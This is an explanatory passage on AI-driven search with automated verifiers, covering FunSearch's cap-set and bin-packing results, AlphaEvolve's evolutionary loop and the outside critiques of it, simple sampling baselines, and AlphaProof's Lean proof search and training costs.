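The researchers read the 512-point cap in a similar way. The loop had added the points in order of priority, and the first 128 had no zeros, a pattern that an unordered list would have hidden. The code also checked whether certain pairs of coordinates, such as the second and the last, were equal. Of the 256 points without zeros, the cap contains exactly those in which at least two of three such pairs match. The other 384 points follow similar but more complicated rules, and the whole construction resembles the one behind the 112-point cap in dimension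 6. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on FunSearch, said of its solutions, "When I study them, I learn something". He is a co-author, but the symmetry is independent evidence for his remark because it led to a better bound.

### Which parts of the system mattered

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the parts of FunSearch by removing them one at a time and searching for a symmetric I(15,10), which has 3,003 strings. Each version had five runs of about 2.5 million programs.

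| Version | What was different | Runs that found the full-size set |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Nothing | 2 of 5 |
| One program per prompt | The prompt contained one earlier program instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One population | There were no separate islands and no resets | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | Every sample came from the starting prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | The model had to write code that output the whole ordered list of strings | 0 of 5 |

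The success counts are weak evidence because there were few runs. If the full system and another version were equally good and had two successes between them, the full system would have both 22% of the time. The average size of the largest set found is more informative, and the full system did best on that too. Removing the skeleton or the evolution was especially harmful.

The version without evolution, a form of best-of-n, failed with a budget on which the full system succeeded twice, so showing the model its earlier successes probably raised the pass probability a good deal. The version with one program per prompt also did worse at finding large caps in dimension 8, which makes its disadvantage more believable than a difference of one run alone would.

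The choice of model mattered less. StarCoder, an openly available model with 15 billion parameters, never found the full-size set in five runs, but the sets it did find were large enough to beat the earlier capacity bound. Randomly editing the code without a language model did worse.

### Cost, and a comparison with a solver

Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that one run of two million programs would cost $800 to $1,400. This assumes two days of running 15 copies of StarCoder, each on its own graphics processor, and five servers with 32 evaluators each. A program therefore costs 0.04 to 0.07 cents to write and test, about a tenth or less of what DeepSeek's model cost per attempt at a software bug in the earlier example. If the cap set runs cost the same, a 512-point cap would take $28,000 to $49,000 on average, because only one run in 35 succeeds. These figures leave out the salaries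 of the people who wrote the skeletons and studied the programs.

They also compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, a program that searches for yes/no values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Each non-zero digit in an admissible set is either a 1 or a 2, so a full-size set with N strings requires N×w yes/no choices. The researchers split each problem into 1,024 cases and ran a solver on each case for at least 50 hours. They did this both with and without extra constraints that Tyrrell had devised by hand to narrow the search.

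| Set | Yes/no choices | Solver alone | FunSearch alone | Solver with Tyrrell's constraints | FunSearch with symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(9,5) | 630 | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| I(10,6) | 1,260 | Not found | Found | Found | Found |
| I(11,7) | 2,310 | Not found | Found | Found | Found |
| I(12,7) | 5,544 | Not found | Found | Not found | Found |
| I(15,10) | 30,030 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Found |

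The solver had ample computer time, using more than 51,000 hours per problem, compared with about 7,700 evaluator-hours and 720 GPU-hours for a two-day FunSearch run. A solver has to determine each digit separately, while a short function determines them all at once. But FunSearch also failed on I(15,10) until people added the symmetry. Unlike FunSearch, a solver can sometimes prove that no solution exists.

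### Bin packing, and how readable the programs are

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that gives each bin a priority for the incoming item.

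One test used 10,000 items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, which is common in models of job scheduling. Best fit used 3.90% more bins than a theoretical minimum. The functions from ten FunSearch runs used 0.44% more on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, and the best used 0.32% more. With a minimum of about 4,000 bins, that is roughly 160 extra bins for best fit and 18 for a typical FunSearch function. FunSearch evolved its functions on sets of 5,000 items, so they also worked on larger sets of the same kind.

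Other researchers doubt how much these functions add to what people know about bin packing. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) analysed FunSearch's best function for items of size 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. Its eleven conditions amount to a simple rule. If an item can go into a bin and leave at most 7 units free, it goes into the bin with the tightest fit. Otherwise it goes into the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a bin with less space than that cannot take another item and should be as full as possible. Ten lines of the function never affect the result. With fewer than 90 items, the function does worse than best fit on average.

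Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed the general strategy of filling a bin only when the fit is tight. Herrmann and Pallez found the best function for Weibull sizes much harder to read, because its last step subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. They needed several sets of experiments to work out what it did. They then wrote a two-parameter rule, which they report is simpler, performs better, and works on a wider range of problems.

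They also point out that they found no earlier research on these particular size distributions. Best fit is a general rule that uses no information about future item sizes, so a function tailored to a known distribution has an obvious advantage over it. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) raises the related concern that evolved functions have mostly been tested on items from the same distribution as their training items, so it is unclear how well they would do on others.

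This criticism applies to the claim that FunSearch's programs teach people something, not to the bin counts. Herrmann and Pallez deliberately set a high standard, under which an interesting idea must explain why a method works and help people design new ones. The symmetry in the I(12,7) program meets at least the second requirement, since people used it to find larger sets. On bin packing, careful human analysis produced a better rule than the evolved code. Before relying on a winning program from such a search, people should therefore try to replace it with a simpler one and test both on inputs unlike those that guided the search.

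## Feeding scores back into the search (AlphaEvolve)

Without earlier programs in its prompts, FunSearch failed on a budget that was enough for the full system. To see how many samples a search without feedback can need, suppose a solution has ten independent parts and the generator gets each part right one time in ten. If the verifier only accepts or rejects whole solutions, all ten parts have to be right in the same sample, which takes about 10¹⁰ tries.

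If the verifier instead returns the number of correct parts, the generator can change one part at a time and keep each change that raises the score. Each part takes about ten tries, so the whole solution takes about 100. Both methods need 33 bits of selection in total, but blind sampling needs them all in a single sample, while feedback spreads them over ten steps of 3.3 bits. With m parts that are each correct with probability q, blind sampling takes (1/q)ᵐ tries and feedback takes m/q.

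The search saves the most tries if the generator changes only the unfinished parts. If it picks a part to change at random each time, it picks the last wrong part about once in ten changes, and the new guess is right one time in ten. Finding the whole solution then takes about 290 tries, still far fewer than 10¹⁰.

### When feedback doesn't help

If the score stays flat until the solution is complete, it can't guide the search, which again takes 10¹⁰ tries. Scores can also be partly flat. If the score rises only when both parts of a pair are right, each of the five pairs takes 100 tries, for a total of 500. With two groups of five parts, the total is 200,000. The number of tries depends mainly on the size of the largest group of parts that have to be right together, which people seldom know in advance.

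A search can also get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Suppose the best design scores 10 and another that shares no parts with it scores 9. A search that reaches the second design would have to change all ten parts at once to do better. Starting again takes far fewer tries. If half of all starts lead to the second design, the search needs two starts on average to find the best one, or about 200 tries. FunSearch's islands and resets serve this purpose, although people running a real search can't tell whether it is stuck or has found the best solution.

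### AlphaEvolve's loop

DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change a whole file with hundreds of lines. The user supplies an evaluation function and a starting program, which must run but can be very crude. Comments in the program mark the blocks that the system may change. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends the system especially for NP-complete and NP-hard optimisation problems.

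1. The program database chooses a parent program to improve and a few others as inspiration. It combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts solutions by type and keeps the best of each type. A promising approach can therefore survive even if its score is not yet among the highest.

2. The prompt builder combines these programs with their scores and with instructions. Users can add equations, code or whole papers, and can list alternative wordings from which the system picks at random to make the samples vary. The language model can also write extra instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

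3. A language model proposes a change. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and produces many candidates, together with the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally produces a much better one. The model usually returns short passages of code to find and the text that should replace them. The rest of the program stays as it was, so finished parts are safe, as in the example with ten parts.

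4. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluation function, if necessary with the cascade of harder and harder tests described earlier.

5. The new program goes into the database with its scores and outputs. The steps run in parallel on many machines, so one slow evaluation doesn't hold up the others.

Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results even on the one measure they cared about. They suspect that programs that do well on different measures have different structures, which makes the prompts more varied.

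AlphaEvolve's search for faster ways to multiply matrices began with a standard program that adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. In one example, 15 successive changes greatly improved the program. They included adding random noise to help the search explore, adding a penalty that pulled the numbers towards whole numbers and half-integers, and widening the range of settings to try.

The goal was to minimize the number of multiplications, which changes only in whole steps. Novikov and colleagues therefore also scored the share of random starting points from which a program reached its best result. A program that reached 49 multiplications from one start in five scored higher than one that did so from one start in fifty, so the search could make progress before any program reached 48.

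### Programs that search, and programs that generalise

For many math problems, a computer can check a candidate much faster than a language model can write one. For example, a simple program can search for a triangle-free graph with as many edges as possible by adding or removing one edge at a time, testing a huge number of graphs in the time one model call takes. Searching over programs that each build only one graph loses this speed advantage.

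In *search mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for constructions. Georgiev and colleagues gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and the best construction found so far. They scored the program by the quality of the best object it found. If 5,000 evolved programs each test a million candidates, the run tests five billion candidates with only 5,000 successful model calls.

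The kind of program that scores best tends to change during a run. Early on, the best programs make large improvements to poor constructions, and later ones fine-tune good constructions. The final construction may therefore come from a chain of different programs, and the last one might do badly from a random start. The construction is easy to check, but how the system reached it can be hard to interpret.

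In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) calls the drop from FunSearch's millions of samples to AlphaEvolve's thousands remarkable and says it would be good to understand how DeepMind achieved it. Stronger models probably explain part of the drop, but in search mode each sample may also start a large search of its own. Comparing only the number of samples makes AlphaEvolve look more efficient than it is.

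In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve looks for a program that solves the problem for any n. Each program's score combines its results over many values of n. Georgiev and colleagues got better general rules when they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small n, perhaps because the model had to look for simpler patterns. These programs are harder to find but more useful to mathematicians, who can try to prove that the rule always works.

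### Results on more than 50 mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems where the goal is to construct an object with some property as large or small as possible. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched constructions are probably already the best possible.

One of the results AlphaEvolve improved concerns the sum of two random numbers drawn independently from the same probability distribution on an interval of length ½. The aim is to choose the distribution so that the highest point of the sum's density is as low as possible. Spreading the probability evenly gives a peak of 2. A known distribution gives π/2, or about 1.571, which was once a candidate for the lowest possible value. AlphaEvolve lowered the record from 1.5098 to 1.5053. Mathematicians have proved only that the peak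 can't go below 1.28. This "autocorrelation" problem suits the method because the score is continuous and quick to compute.

Another is the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres of equal size can touch a central one without overlapping. In dimension 11, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. Davis notes that the proven upper limit is 868, and thinks the two mathematical papers that had reached 592 look more interesting than AlphaEvolve's result, since one studied symmetry and the other extended a general optimisation method. Some other gains were also very small, such as lowering the bound in an Erdős problem about the overlap of sets from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

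Davis also objected that DeepMind had published only the problems with improved results. To judge how well the system worked without expert tuning, outsiders also needed to know the other problems tried, the human time spent and the number of attempts. The later study by Georgiev and colleagues met part of this objection by describing every problem they tried, including the failures.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

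AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The obvious method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7×7, or 49, multiplications.

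The saving matters because the method can be repeated. Each entry of the 4×4 matrix can be a block of a larger matrix, so each of the 48 multiplications can use the method again. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, five rounds take about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Davis points out that the growth rate, about n^2.79 for large n, is still far above the best theoretical rate of about n^2.37, although the methods that achieve that lower rate are useless in practice.

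Earlier methods had gone below 49 under other conditions. Shmuel Winograd's 1968 method uses 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers. It relies on a×b being equal to b×a, which is false when a and b are blocks, so it can't be used repeatedly in this way. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a method with 47 that works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve's method is therefore the first with 48 multiplications that both works for complex numbers and can be used repeatedly.

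Davis doubted its value for real numbers, since a complex multiplication takes three real ones. Depending on how many of the 48 are complex, the method needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications. Within weeks, in June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic greatly weakened this objection by publishing an improved method that also uses 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's result is still an advance, but a modest one.

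AlphaEvolve reduced the best known number of scalar multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For example, it cut the count for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix from 66 to 63. For two 3×3 matrices, it matched the record of 23 but did not beat it. Most of the results started from a simple program, but for some sizes the researchers got further by putting their own ideas into the starting code.

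### Gains in Google's systems

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own software and hardware, including the system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs even if its processors are idle, so poor assignments waste capacity. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula that ranks machines for each job, using a simulator based on past workloads as the verifier. Novikov and colleagues tested the formula on recent workloads not used in the search, then deployed it across Google's machines. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovered 0.7% of computing resources on average. These measurements are stronger evidence than a high score in the simulator because they come from real machines.

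AlphaEvolve also searched for a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces on Google's AI chips. The rule it found made that part of the code 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The search took days, compared with months of engineering work. AlphaEvolve also sped up two parts of other low-level code, one by 32% and the other by 15%.

AlphaEvolve's change to a chip's circuit design was less impressive. It removed some unnecessary bits that Google's standard design tools independently caught at a later stage. All these figures come from Google. Davis thought them impressive but said he lacked the information to evaluate them in depth.

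### What happened on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, used AlphaEvolve on 67 solved and unsolved problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved several, but fell far short on some. The researchers add that experts using traditional methods could probably have made some of the improvements too.

One of AlphaEvolve's successes in generalizer mode was a rule for building small Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. The sets lie in a grid with p points along each side, where p is prime and lines that leave one side come back at the opposite one. In three dimensions, for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, the rule gives a set of p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The previous best rule had the same first two terms but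 was less precise about the rest, so the gain was small. Other AI systems helped to prove some of these results, as the next section describes.

Many approaches that had worked in three dimensions failed in four. AlphaEvolve still found a good rule, but it was almost the same as one in a published paper, differing only on a small part of the grid. The researchers hadn't given AlphaEvolve that paper, although it might have been in the underlying model's training data.

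AlphaEvolve had more trouble with a related problem, Nikodym sets. In three dimensions, it proposed a complicated construction that was hard to analyse. The researchers simplified it by hand and found a better construction, which improved on the literature. In a two-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve fell well short of the known result until the researchers told it what size was possible.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve works best when a problem has a smooth score to optimize, and sometimes does poorly otherwise. It is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try, but is probably the wrong tool when progress needs a new, deep idea. As with cap sets, the examples it finds can improve a bound from only one side.

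The problems took an average of at most a few hours each to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes other experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

#### Cheap and expensive models

The study also compared a strong language model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token, running the strong model 20 times and the cheap one 50 times on the autocorrelation problem. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still much cheaper overall, and it beat the previous record for a few dollars.

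In the search for Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. This fits the earlier rule that a lower price makes up for a lower pass probability only if that probability isn't practically zero. Mixing in cheap models sometimes worked better than using only expensive ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that weaker models add variety, even though their ideas are worse on average.

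With 20 parallel search threads instead of 2, AlphaEvolve beat the autocorrelation record much sooner but made more model calls in total. Independent samples can be run in parallel without increasing the total number of calls needed.

### Does the evolution matter?

Evolution should help if good programs are easier to reach from other good programs than from scratch. Novikov and colleagues tested this with a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the model the same starting program every time. This version did worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, averaged over three runs.

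Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) reached a similar conclusion with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI. It prefers parents with high scores and few offspring, rejects new programs that are nearly identical to old ones, and gradually favours the language models that produce the largest improvements. In one test, the system had to pack 26 circles of any sizes into a unit square to maximise the sum of their radii, and it slightly beat AlphaEvolve's result with 150 programs.

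On the same problem, Lange and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the program to edit. Always editing the starting program, without feedback, did worst. Always editing the best program so far improved quickly, then stalled, as one would expect at a local optimum. ShinkaEvolve's mixture did best.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, came to a different conclusion. They tested ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. One simple method repeatedly gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt for a complete program and kept the best result. The other worked in rounds of 20 programs. Each new prompt included three programs from the previous round with their results. These were chosen at random from the programs that had run without errors, regardless of score.

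Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. Gideoni worked partly at Sakana AI, Risi is based there, and the ShinkaEvolve team helped with the runs, so the comparison doesn't look like an unfair test by rivals. Gideoni and colleagues also adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it wasn't competitive otherwise.

The table shows the results, with the records from before AlphaEvolve. Bold marks the $20 results that beat those records.

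| Problem | Better if | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation problem | lower | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation problem | higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | **0.8955** | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | **0.3521** | **0.3521** | **0.3521** |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
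| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Largest to smallest distance, 16 points | lower | 12.890 | 12.88926 | **12.88923** | **12.88923** | **12.88923** |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | **0.0365** |
| Kissing number, dimension 11 | higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | **2.63598** | 2.632 | **2.63590** |

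Independent sampling's wins are less impressive than the counts suggest. Of the four problems on which it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, two were ties. On the other two (sums and differences, and the kissing number), both methods fell well short of the older record. ShinkaEvolve and the sequential method each beat four records, while independent sampling beat two. AlphaEvolve beat nine, but those nine came from a list of its successes, and it had more expert guidance and an unknown, probably much larger, budget.

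The comparison is also noisy because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, but it is hard to find a clear advantage for ShinkaEvolve over the sequential method. In another test, on ten hard optimisation problems with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them.

#### How the results could fit together

The two tests used "random search" to mean different things. Lange and colleagues had a model edit one starting program, and an edit to a weak program usually gives another weak program. Gideoni and colleagues had a model write a complete program every time, so a strong model could start with the best approach it could generate.

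Their programs could also run for up to five minutes and use standard optimisation routines. A circle-packing program can try an arrangement, measure it, move the circles and repeat. This feedback within each sample leaves less for the outer loop to do. FunSearch's priority functions did no such search, and its model was much weaker, so it makes sense that FunSearch failed without evolution.

The sequential method also uses feedback, because the model can read earlier programs and their results. It beat independent sampling on four problems, lost on two and tied on three. This is weak evidence that some kind of feedback helps, but there is little evidence for complicated ways of selecting parents.

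The prompt and the formulation of the problem can matter more than the choice of method. ShinkaEvolve reached its best circle packing in all three runs with a prompt full of expert advice, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. On the uncertainty inequality, a formulation that allowed a larger class of functions improved the result from 0.3521 to 0.3482 for every method, a gain about 20 times as large as the one from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

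Published comparisons between systems therefore need caution. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine with matched settings. These results can help rank evolutionary systems, but measuring what evolution adds requires a comparison with plain sampling.

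In data science competitions, feedback was essential because a language model's first attempts almost never ran without errors. Gideoni and colleagues therefore had to let both of their simple methods, independent sampling and a sequential method, use the error messages to fix their programs. The sequential method then matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, on six of ten competitions, while independent sampling did so on only two.

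Feedback misled the search when the methods designed sequences of model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. Each design's score came from only 90 answers, so luck could move it by up to about five percentage points. The best of 50 equally good designs could therefore look around ten points better than it was. The designs the searches chose scored more than ten points lower on new questions, and a simple majority vote did better. Retesting the most promising designs more carefully largely fixed the problem.

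### Partial credit and training during the search

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) shows how cheap such searches have become. The problem is to fill a grid with as many 1s as possible so that no choice of three rows and three columns has 1s at all nine crossings. Using OpenEvolve, the researchers found the exact maximum for three grid sizes, such as 116 for 11 rows and 21 columns, because their grids matched upper limits that mathematicians had already proved. Each grid size cost less than $30.

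The score gave credit for near misses so that the search could keep promising ideas that weren't yet valid. Every program produced two grids. The first had to obey the rule and earned points for its 1s. Those points were doubled if the grid matched the search's best so far and quadrupled if it beat it. The second grid could break the rule and earned up to half a point, depending on how few violations it had compared with a random grid. A grid with a tenth of the expected violations earned 0.45, and one with half of them earned 0.25.

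The search matched the known answer for only four of seven solved sizes. Bhan and colleagues found lower bounds for 41 other open sizes, but they know of no earlier published ones, so it is hard to tell how good the new bounds are. They didn't compare the search with plain sampling. Like Georgiev and colleagues, they found that cheap models were good enough for a first program but that stronger ones were needed to get close to the upper limits.

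All the systems above leave the language model unchanged and put earlier programs in its prompt. A prompt usually contains only a few programs, while training can use thousands. Two newer systems, ThetaEvolve (2025) and TTT-Discover (2026), also train the model during the search, on that one problem only, so that it becomes more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones.

In the ten-part example, the generator at first gets each part right one time in ten and a complete solution once in 10¹⁰ tries. If training on partial successes raised the chance for each part to one in two, a complete solution would appear about once in 1,000 tries. At nine in ten, it would appear about once in three. Training could therefore make plain sampling practical, but at the start it still needs a score that rewards partial progress.

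Training also uses compute and requires access to the model's weights, or a service that can change them. As noted earlier, the model could also learn from the verifier's mistakes. Novikov and colleagues mention an earlier system that combined evolution with continued training, and say that its benefits at AlphaEvolve's scale need more investigation. Gideoni and colleagues didn't test any such system, so their results don't show whether training would beat plain sampling on the same budget.

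## Searching for proofs with a proof checker (AlphaProof)

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve had a number to improve, such as the size of a cap set, but the proof checker Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. It rejects a proof that lacks only its last step, just as it rejects an empty one. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing Lean proofs, therefore uses a network to estimate how far an unfinished proof is from the end.

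### Legal steps and useful steps

Users write Lean proofs as a series of commands called tactics. After each one, Lean displays the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. A tactic might split a goal in two, apply a known theorem, or pass an inequality to an arithmetic solver. If a tactic doesn't apply, Lean returns an error immediately, so a search can drop that step without finishing the proof.

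A legal step can still be useless. For example, in a proof about a number n, Lean will always accept a step that adds n = n to the list of known facts.

Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the generator proposes the right next step 5% of the time. The chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. If the search could detect each correct step as soon as it appeared, it would need about 20 proposals per step, or 400 in total.

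Lean's check of each step closes only part of that gap. If half of the proposals are illegal, discarding them raises the chance that a surviving step is right to 10%, and the chance of a complete proof to 10⁻²⁰, which is a million times higher but still hopelessly small. The rest of the improvement has to come from judging which legal steps lead toward a proof.

Errors in that judgement compound. Suppose it leaves two steps to choose from in every position, one of them wrong, and the search never rules out the wrong one. The number of open positions then doubles with each step, and the search needs about 21 million proposals. If a wrong step survives in only one position out of five, the search needs about 3,700.

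Dividing the proof into lemmas also helps, for the same reason that smaller groups of parts did in the ten-part example. Four lemmas of five steps each would take about 13 million blind tries in total. But someone has to state the lemmas first, and in a hard proof that may be most of the work.

A better generator makes the estimate of progress less important:

| Chance that a proposed step is right | Whole 20-step proofs needed, sampled blind | Single steps needed, if progress is visible |
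|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 10²⁶ | 400 |
| 50% | about 1 million | 40 |
| 80% | 87 | 25 |
| 95% | 3 | 21 |

A search has to work step by step at 5%, but at 95% it is simplest to write the whole proof and check it with Lean. The table is simplified, since steps in real proofs differ in difficulty and most theorems have many proofs, but it helps explain why the designs of 2026 differ so much from AlphaProof.

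### The network and the tree search

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof in full. Its network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The network takes Lean's display of the current proof state as input and produces a few tactics to try and an estimate of the number of steps left in the proof.

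The network guides a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. One round, or simulation, works as follows.

1. The search starts from the statement and follows the most promising tactics to a position that it hasn't examined yet. The choice depends on the network's probabilities, the estimated steps left, and how often the search has already gone that way.

2. The network proposes six tactics there, and Lean runs them. The search discards the ones that fail and merges those that lead to the same position.

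3. The estimate for the new position goes back up the path, so the next round starts with better numbers.

The search converts the estimated number of steps remaining into a score between 0 and 1. A position five steps from the end scores 0.96, one 20 steps away 0.83, and one 100 steps away 0.37. Under the settings in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, a position gets a second batch of six tactics only after about 2,150 visits, so the search broadens slowly and only at positions it visits often.

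When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the proof needs all of them. The search works on the subgoal that looks hardest, which makes sense because effort on the easy ones is wasted if the hard one can't be proved. To measure how many steps are left after a split, the search counts only the longest branch. Splitting 20 steps into two branches of ten counts as ten steps left, while splitting off one trivial step leaves 19. Adding up the branches would give 20 in both cases. Hubert and colleagues preferred the longest branch because it encourages balanced splits.

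AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier position, whereas a Go program has to commit to a move and then wait for its opponent. The search continues until AlphaProof finds a proof or runs out of budget. If it finds one, Lean rechecks the complete proof from the beginning.

Some of the resulting proofs are very short. Problem 2 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, is to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃ·bᵇ·cᶜ·dᵈ is less than 1 for positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1. AlphaProof's proof has two tactics. One uses a standard inequality between averages to bound the product of powers by a² + b² + c² + d². The other passes the remaining inequality to an arithmetic solver, with four cubes such as (a−b)³ as hints. Choosing hints suits sampling well because Lean can quickly check whether a set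 of them works. Longer proofs in the supplement are hard for people to read, and several use "and" as a variable name.

### Training on 80 million statements

Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a position with the tactic a person chose there. This taught the network to imitate human Lean proofs. To improve beyond imitation, AlphaProof had to practise on far more statements than people had ever written in Lean.

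The team therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into formal statements. They began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. As the translator improved, AlphaProof checked new translations by trying to prove them equivalent to an expert's version, which eventually gave 70,000 good examples. The translator turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements by translating each one many times.

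In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator translated 60% correctly when given one try at each. A wrong translation is still a definite claim that AlphaProof can prove or disprove, so it matters much less here than it does for an open problem.

Then, in the main training loop, a scheduling program picked a statement and randomly chose whether the search would try to prove or disprove it. The program favoured statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and almost never returned to ones that AlphaProof always solved. The search budget started at 250 simulations and grew by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000. The network trained on every proof or disproof that Lean accepted, learning to propose the tactics that had worked and to predict how many steps remained. The improved network then made the next searches stronger, in the same loop of amplification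 and distillation as in AlphaGo Zero.

The training data contained no failed attempts, so the network saw no examples of hopeless positions. Its estimate probably reflects how long a proof would be if one exists, more than whether one exists. That may be good enough for contest problems, which always have a solution, but it is a more doubtful guide for open conjectures.

The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the main loop took about 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. This made the search much more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far longer searches.

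### Training on variants of one problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on that one problem. A Gemini model writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and related problems, and a program makes further small changes to the assumptions and goals. The most promising variants then serve as examples for new ones, over up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of statements for a single problem. AlphaProof runs its training loop on them, starting from the fully trained network, and keeps trying the original problem.

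Training on variants of the target problem is a way to get partial credit from a verifier that only answers yes or no. Lean gives no credit for coming close to a proof of the target, but it accepts proofs of easier variants, and each one makes the network a little better at that kind of problem. The method helps only if the network can prove some of the variants and they resemble the target in the right way. A problem that needs a new idea may have no such variants.

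### Benchmark scores and their price

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had written out in Lean. The problems come from school competitions (miniF2F), past Olympiads excluding geometry, and the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) prices 27.5 hours on the same kind of chip at about $60. The rough costs in the table use that rate and leave out the main training.

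| Average compute per problem | Rough cost | School competitions | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 chip-minutes | $0.07 | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | $26 | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | $2,600 | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | $26,000 | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The strongest earlier system in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 88.9% of the school problems and 5.3% of the Putnam problems. AlphaProof's lead on the Putnam set is far too large to be explained by quirks of the test. The school scores are less comparable because Hubert and colleagues used a corrected version of that set.

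The Olympiad score rises by four to five percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, from a few cents to $26,000. Coverage in plain sampling grew in much the same way. Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants often makes it possible to solve problems that search alone can't, but their table has no plain search with 50 or 500 chip-days, so it can't separate the effect of the training from that of a hundred or a thousand times more compute. Using 500 chip-days on each of the 258 Olympiad problems would take 129,000 chip-days, more than the whole main training loop.

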